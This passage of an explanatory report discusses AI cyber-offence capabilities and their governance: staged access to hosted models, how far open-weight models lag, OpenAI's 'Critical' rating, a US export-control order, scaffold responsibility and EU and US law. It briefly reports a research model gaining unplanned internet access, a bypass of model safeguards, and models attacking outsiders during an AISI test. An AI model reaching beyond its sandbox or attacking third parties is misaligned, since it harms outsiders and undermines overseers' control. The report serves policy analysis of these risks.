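| **Can it refuse a harmful request?** | No | Yes | Yes, but users can remove this training |
| **Can its maker detect misuse?** | No | Often, from customers' requests | Not when people run their own copies |
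| **Can its maker cut off a user?** | No | Yes | No |
| **Can its maker withdraw it?** | Not from people who have copies | Yes | Not from people who have copies |

Hosted models allow staged access, in which defenders get the strongest abilities first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and gives approved security professionals models that block fewer requests. According to Mosk, OpenAI restricts risky cyber requests in its public models and offers less restricted versions only to security professionals it has vetted.

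Staged access has drawbacks. Independent researchers, who find many flaws in large companies' software, had no access to Mythos Preview. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing members' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but they found about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software, so some of the benefit may have spread beyond the programme.

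Mosk also compares the restriction to an export control, because a private company decided which countries' firms could use the best tool to secure their software. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, defenders will need access to such models, and the question is how Britain can use the best ones without becoming dependent on their makers.

Some people doubt that safety was Anthropic's only reason for holding Mythos back. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) argues that the model was very expensive to run and that the company seemed to lack the resources for a general release. Safety and limited resources could both have been reasons.

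### How long restrictions last

Staged access gives defenders extra time only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On single tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

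The estimate for cyber ranges is weaker because AISI has only a few of them. AISI also didn't try to get the best possible results from the open-weight models, so the gap may be smaller than estimated. But AISI compared them with models released before Mythos Preview, and warned that open-weight developers might not match the jump to Mythos Preview as quickly. If they do, an open-weight model that can finish Zero Energy could appear in the first half of 2027.

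A delay of four to seven months can give defenders ample time to patch some software but almost no help with other software, because patching speeds vary widely. If the number of unpatched systems keeps halving at the rates in the Cyentia data, organisations would patch about 98% of systems in four months where the halving time is 22 days. Where it is 900 days, they would patch only 9% in four months and 15% in seven. The data come from before 2021, and the calculation assumes that a patch already exists.

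Price is another difference. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who needs many attempts may choose a cheap model that usually fails over a reliable but expensive one.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AI companies also set their own rules for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber risk. It rates a model "High" if the model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when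 given only a general goal.

Under the 2025 rules, a "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them while the model is still in development. The extra requirement makes sense because a "Critical" model could do damage before release if someone stole it or it reached the internet during a test.

The second danger has already led OpenAI to pause work on its most capable models. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it stopped training and evaluating them for 11 days from 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also reviews each model before its own staff can use it, and again before release.

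OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" and still released them, with safeguards against misuse. Customers therefore depend on those safeguards and on OpenAI's own judgement that they are good enough.

### Rules for models and rules for systems

Governments have also tried to control individual models. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

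Riegler and colleagues use this episode to argue that rules aimed at a model fail to address the system around it. According to Anthropic, the order followed a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards. The company replied that the flaws the bypass exposed were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without one. There was no agreed way to measure how much the bypass had added. Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 scale for this, on which a bypass scores zero if a public tool could achieve the same result with similar effort.

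The argument also rests on evidence that scaffolds affect what a model can do. In the researchers' own test, a very small model depended on the hand-made parts around it. They also cite a study in which the same model's success rate on 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. They therefore want scaffold builders to share responsibility for assessing what the whole system can do.

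The researchers acknowledge that criminals won't assess their own scaffolds, so the duty would bind only companies, testers and others who publish or rely on capability figures. They also acknowledge that restricting a model buys time, and may be a sensible precaution because its developer can't foresee what it will be able to do in other people's scaffolds. They therefore consider restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient.

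Success in AISI's Zero Energy tests depended on the model used, which supports keeping some attention on models. Attackers also used the ARTEX framework successfully with cheap models, so there is reason to consider the system as well. But a rule against such frameworks would be hard to enforce, because copies of ARTEX kept spreading after its developer removed the original.

Existing law covers only parts of the dual-use risk. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, whichever tool the attacker uses. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models and, if necessary, restrict a model's availability. The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027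 and August 2028.

Riegler and colleagues point out that the AI Act has no clear category for someone who builds a scaffold around another company's model. Under Commission guidance, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Building a scaffold involves no training, so it does not meet this threshold.

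Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

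That liability could be hard to assign. In AISI's July incident, for example, models made by Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outsiders during a test that AISI had set up.
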